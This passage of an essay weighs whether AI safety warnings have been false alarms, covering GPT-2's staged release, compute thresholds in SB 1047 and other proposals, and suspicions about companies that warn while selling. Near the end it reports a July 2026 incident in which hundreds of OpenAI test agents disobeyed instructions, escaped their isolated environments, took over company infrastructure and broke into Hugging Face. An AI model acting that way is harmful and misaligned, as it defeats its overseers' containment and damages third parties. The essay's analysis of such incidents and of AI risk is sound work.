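A safe step may change the danger itself, as well as what people know about it. One commenter thought Putin had made so many threats earlier in the war that they had lost their force, so letting Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles into Russia in 2024 was safer than it would have been at the start. The same commenter expected practice to help defenders against attackers who use AI. If defenders have spent enough time using models trained with 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to stop attackers with similar models, they could probably also stop an attacker whose model was trained with ten times as much computation.

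If this is right, the hazard may fall even as the steps get larger, and Alexander's rising graph is wrong. Another commenter asked whether enough defenders with weaker models could stop an attacker with a much stronger one. The defenders' models might also be unreliable, or belong to rival companies and warring countries. The two commenters then argued over an analogy of monkeys fighting a human. Ten monkeys could probably overpower one human dropped into a jungle without warning, but a human with a few weeks to prepare might make a bow and arrows.

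Whether practice helps thus depends on how large the next step is, how much time the defenders have, and whether they have had anything to practice on. If nothing has gone wrong, they have learned little about stopping an attack, so anyone who relies on this argument has to point to real attacks that defenders stopped, not just to an absence of incidents. And if Putin's threats no longer frighten anyone, he may have more reason to carry one out.

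## The argument applied to AI warnings, from GPT-2 to 2026

Other writers cite a failed warning that Alexander's post leaves out. It concerned GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for a page or more. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released the full version nine months later, and nothing terrible happened.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

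In *Better language models and their implications*, its announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, OpenAI wrote that it was holding the model back "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people tend to remember OpenAI using.

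This is close to what the doctor says in Alexander's drug story. OpenAI claimed only that the model might do harm, and gave no probability or date. Some of its staff may have held stronger views in private. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei constantly insisted inside OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release. Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement. The slogan may therefore describe what some people at OpenAI believed, but it isn't what the company told the public.

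Many researchers disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the next day that academics who worked on language had mostly reacted badly. Some said that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to generate media hype. Packt Hub collected tweets about the decision, including one in which the researcher Mark Riedl called it "a win-win-win for OpenAI", partly because the company got to talk about saving the world. People have thus accused AI companies of issuing warnings for publicity since the GPT-2 warning.

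In February, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it changed its policy to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse after each. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. Synced (2019) dates the release of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to 5 November.

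Outside researchers found that people could misuse GPT-2. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers surveyed by Cornell researchers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already published (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

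The delay itself is probably not what prevented the harm. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. From November anyone could download the original. By June 2024, training a model of its class from scratch cost about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). A few spammers may have used GPT-2 without anyone noticing, but the concern about this model was a false alarm.

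### Right for the wrong reasons

One of the sceptics of 2019 has since changed his mind about the larger question. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls going to a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2. Carlini, a security researcher, was there for Google and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks that GPT-2 harmed nobody, but he now says he was "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless only because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about what later models could do had the better argument. (Carlini wrote this in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.)

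Phishing is a good example of a real danger that OpenAI listed in 2019, when its model, GPT-2, was too weak to pose it. Without a language model, a scammer must spend hours or days researching a particular person to fool them, so careful scams are worthwhile only against rich targets. As Carlini explains, a language model can do the same research in minutes or hours at a tiny fraction of the cost, and the price of using such models had fallen about a hundredfold in three years. He cites research that found phishing with language models much more effective than the usual template emails.

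Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the announcement, looked back on it in a 2024 essay that Willison quotes. Clark thinks that harms that people forecast from a good understanding of the technology will happen at some point. But he says that he and others "have a poor record" of working out when, on what scale, and how severe they will be.

This is almost Alexander's argument, but Clark, who gave one of the warnings, takes it as a reason for restraint in regulation. Governments rarely give up powers once they have them, so he is wary of strong laws based on a danger whose timing is unknown. He now disagrees with proposals to license AI developers or to halt development worldwide. He still stands by the 2019 announcement's advice that governments should monitor what AI systems can do. Alexander also wants developers to keep testing, so the two men agree on the least demanding precaution, but they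 differ on whether such a danger justifies more demanding ones.

Clark's point about scale and severity also fits a later case. In his newsletter, he describes an experiment in which language models were more persuasive than people in some circumstances, and remarks that "the things people worry about keep on happening". The participants became harder to persuade as the experiment went on, perhaps because they began to recognize the models' style. People who had warned about persuasive AI were right that it would come, but its effect was weaker than a single trial would have suggested.

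### From 10^23 to 10^26

In Alexander's AI example, critics complain that safety advocates feared models trained with 10^23 FLOP, then 10^24, and now 10^25. Alexander gives 10^25 as the limit in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models.

The limit was in fact ten times higher. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covers adapted versions of those models made with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI also used the 10^26 threshold. A website defending the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the models it would cover as substantially more powerful than any that then existed. The bill's supporters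 were therefore not calling any existing model dangerous, so the safety of existing models could not have proved them wrong.

The bill, which never became law, would also have required more than the testing Alexander describes. Developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. From 2026 they would have needed an independent audit every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage.

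Other people did propose the lower limits that Alexander's critics complain about. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, suggested that the US government regulate models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, was above that limit, and a critic argued that the rules would in effect have banned its release. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, first proposed rules that would have covered Llama 2 and later mentioned a limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Centre for Future Generations wanted governments to ban the open release of models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more.

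Most of these figures come from different groups that disagreed at about the same time, though together they resemble the series that Alexander's critics describe. Only the Center for AI Policy clearly raised its limit. It would be unfair to blame SB 1047's supporters for a limit of 10^23 that someone else proposed. The low limits were not typical either. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander writes that most AI safety organizations stayed neutral on whether developers should publish their models, and that the few whose proposals would have prevented publication regarded this as collateral damage.

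At least one warning made a fairly specific prediction. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the nonprofit Palisade Research, called for the government to stop the release of Llama 2. He thought the model was more likely to cause over $1 billion in damage than under $1 million. Meta released it in July 2023, and no damage on that scale has come to light. Alexander's readers asked for a failed prediction of this sort and could not find one. Such a failure should reduce trust in the forecaster more than a vague worry would.

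Size is also a worse measure of danger for AI than for a drug, because 250 mg of a drug has the same effect every year, while developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. If their methods became twice as efficient every year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP ten years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 10^27 today. The safety of the first 10^24 models would be little evidence that the later one was safe. The Center for AI Safety therefore planned to revise its limit as methods improved, which would mean lowering it. SB 1047's cost condition would have worked the other way. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would buy twice as much of it, and a model would have to be larger before the law applied. The law was meant to catch the first dangerous model, but could then have missed it if training cost less than $100 million.

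### Companies that warn and sell

Unlike the doctor in the drug story, who neither makes the drug nor profits from it, AI companies make and sell the models they warn about. By 2026, this had become the main reason people gave for ignoring the warnings.

*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) lists what the company did in the first half of the year, which gave critics plenty of material. Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the danger of AI to civilization. The company weakened its own safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, Mythos, from the public, and called for the industry to slow down. It then released the model and filed to sell shares on the stock market. A customer could reasonably ask why Anthropic was selling a model by summer that it had considered too risky for the public in spring.

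Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls such warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. He complains that AI researchers give round numbers for the chance of human extinction, that journalists repeat them, and that nobody explains how extinction would happen. He suspects that the warnings distract people from everyday harms such as copyright theft and biased decisions, or that the companies want regulations that their smaller rivals can't afford. Though he criticizes the people giving the warnings, Jones shares some of their fears. He calls the existential threat "very real" and mentions AI that might build biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

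Anthropic's sequence of caution followed by sale is weaker evidence about its motives than it looks. A company might hold a model back while it added safeguards and others repaired their defenses, and then release it, whether it sincerely feared misuse or wanted publicity. OpenAI followed this course with GPT-2 over nine months and published its reasons for going ahead. An account of what changed between the warning and the sale would help distinguish the two motives.

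In his October 2026 post, Alexander responds to all the stories about motives together and calls them "clearly false". He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, both became campaigners in 2023. Other people were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

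Alexander also shows that some company leaders had these fears before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligent AI in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worried about a race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be stupid. Anthropic's experience supports him, because by mid-June the White House had shut down the company's flagship models, and Stan writes that Anthropic's warnings had been turned against it.

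The evidence from 2013 makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product. It is weaker evidence against the milder suspicion that companies sincerely fear AI but choose when and how loudly to say so with their business in mind. The charge that companies want laws to crush small rivals fits some proposals better than others. SB 1047 would have applied only to developers who spent over $100 million on training a model, or over $10 million on adapting one that the bill already covered. A ban on publishing models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would have protected the big companies from competition from free models, but nonprofits proposed that limit.

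Even if the cynics were right about every company's motives, AI would be no less dangerous, just as Biden's health did not depend on his accusers' motives.

### The warners' record

A forecast of extinction is nearly impossible to check against experience. Jones mocks Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, for putting the chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years at 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year. Someone who began with even odds between Hubinger's forecast and no risk would still think, after ten safe years, that there was a 47% chance Hubinger's forecast was the correct one. Nobody would be left to look back on an extinction forecast that came true, so all the ones people can look back on did not, whether or not the forecasters were sensible.

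Listeners can still check what the same people predicted about other things. The journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) does this in *The AI people have been right a lot* and concludes that he was wrong to dismiss people who, in 2015, expected AI to transform the world. Neither OpenAI nor the transformer, the design behind today's language models, existed yet, so their argument rested mostly on abstract reasoning and on extending trends far into the future. Matthews distrusted that method, but he writes that it worked "shockingly well" in this case, and he now trusts the people who used it.

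This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI safety advocates are always wrong. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj recalls how fanciful their ideas seemed in 2015, when people kept comparing them to the *Terminator* films. But Matthews picked this group after seeing that it was right. He himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. To know how far to trust the method, someone would need to count the groups that made strange forecasts, including the forgotten ones, which the argument about coffee also failed to do.

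The advocates' correct predictions were also mainly about how capable AI would become. That makes their warnings more plausible, because an incapable system like GPT-2 can't do much damage, but it doesn't settle whether people will manage to control a capable one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Alexander allowed AI until the year 2500 to become able to "hack important systems". It took about 20 months.

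In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' cybersecurity skills when hundreds of them disobeyed their instructions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. (In 2019 Hugging Face had followed OpenAI's example and declined to release the large version of GPT-2.) To get in, the agents escaped the closed environments meant to isolate them, took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and reached the internet.

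This confirms the warning that AI would become able to hack real organizations. OpenAI's examples in 2019 were all of people misusing a model, but in 2026 the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. SB 1047 came closer to anticipating this, because its definition of critical harm included damage done by a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. The damage at Hugging Face was far below the bill's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million, but the kind of behavior was the same. Jones wrote in October 2026 that fears such as loss of control had not come to pass, but that had stopped being true three months earlier.

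The break-in also complicates Alexander's advice to keep testing. He was right that a tenth test can find what the first nine did not. But this test itself led to the harm, so tests of dangerous abilities need strong containment, and they are more expensive and riskier than his argument implies.

The events of July 2026 don't show that GPT-2 was dangerous, that the forecast about Llama 2 was correct, or that 10^23 FLOP was the right place for a limit. Those warnings were about particular models, so later models can't make them true.

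How much the break-in should change someone's forecast of extinction depends on what else they believe. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10%. If they think a break-in like this was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that will survive, they should raise their estimate to about 18%. If they think capable AI would produce such incidents in either world, they should leave it at 10%. People who agree on all the facts about the Hugging Face break-in can still disagree about which view is right, and to settle it they would have to argue about whether developers can learn to control their agents.
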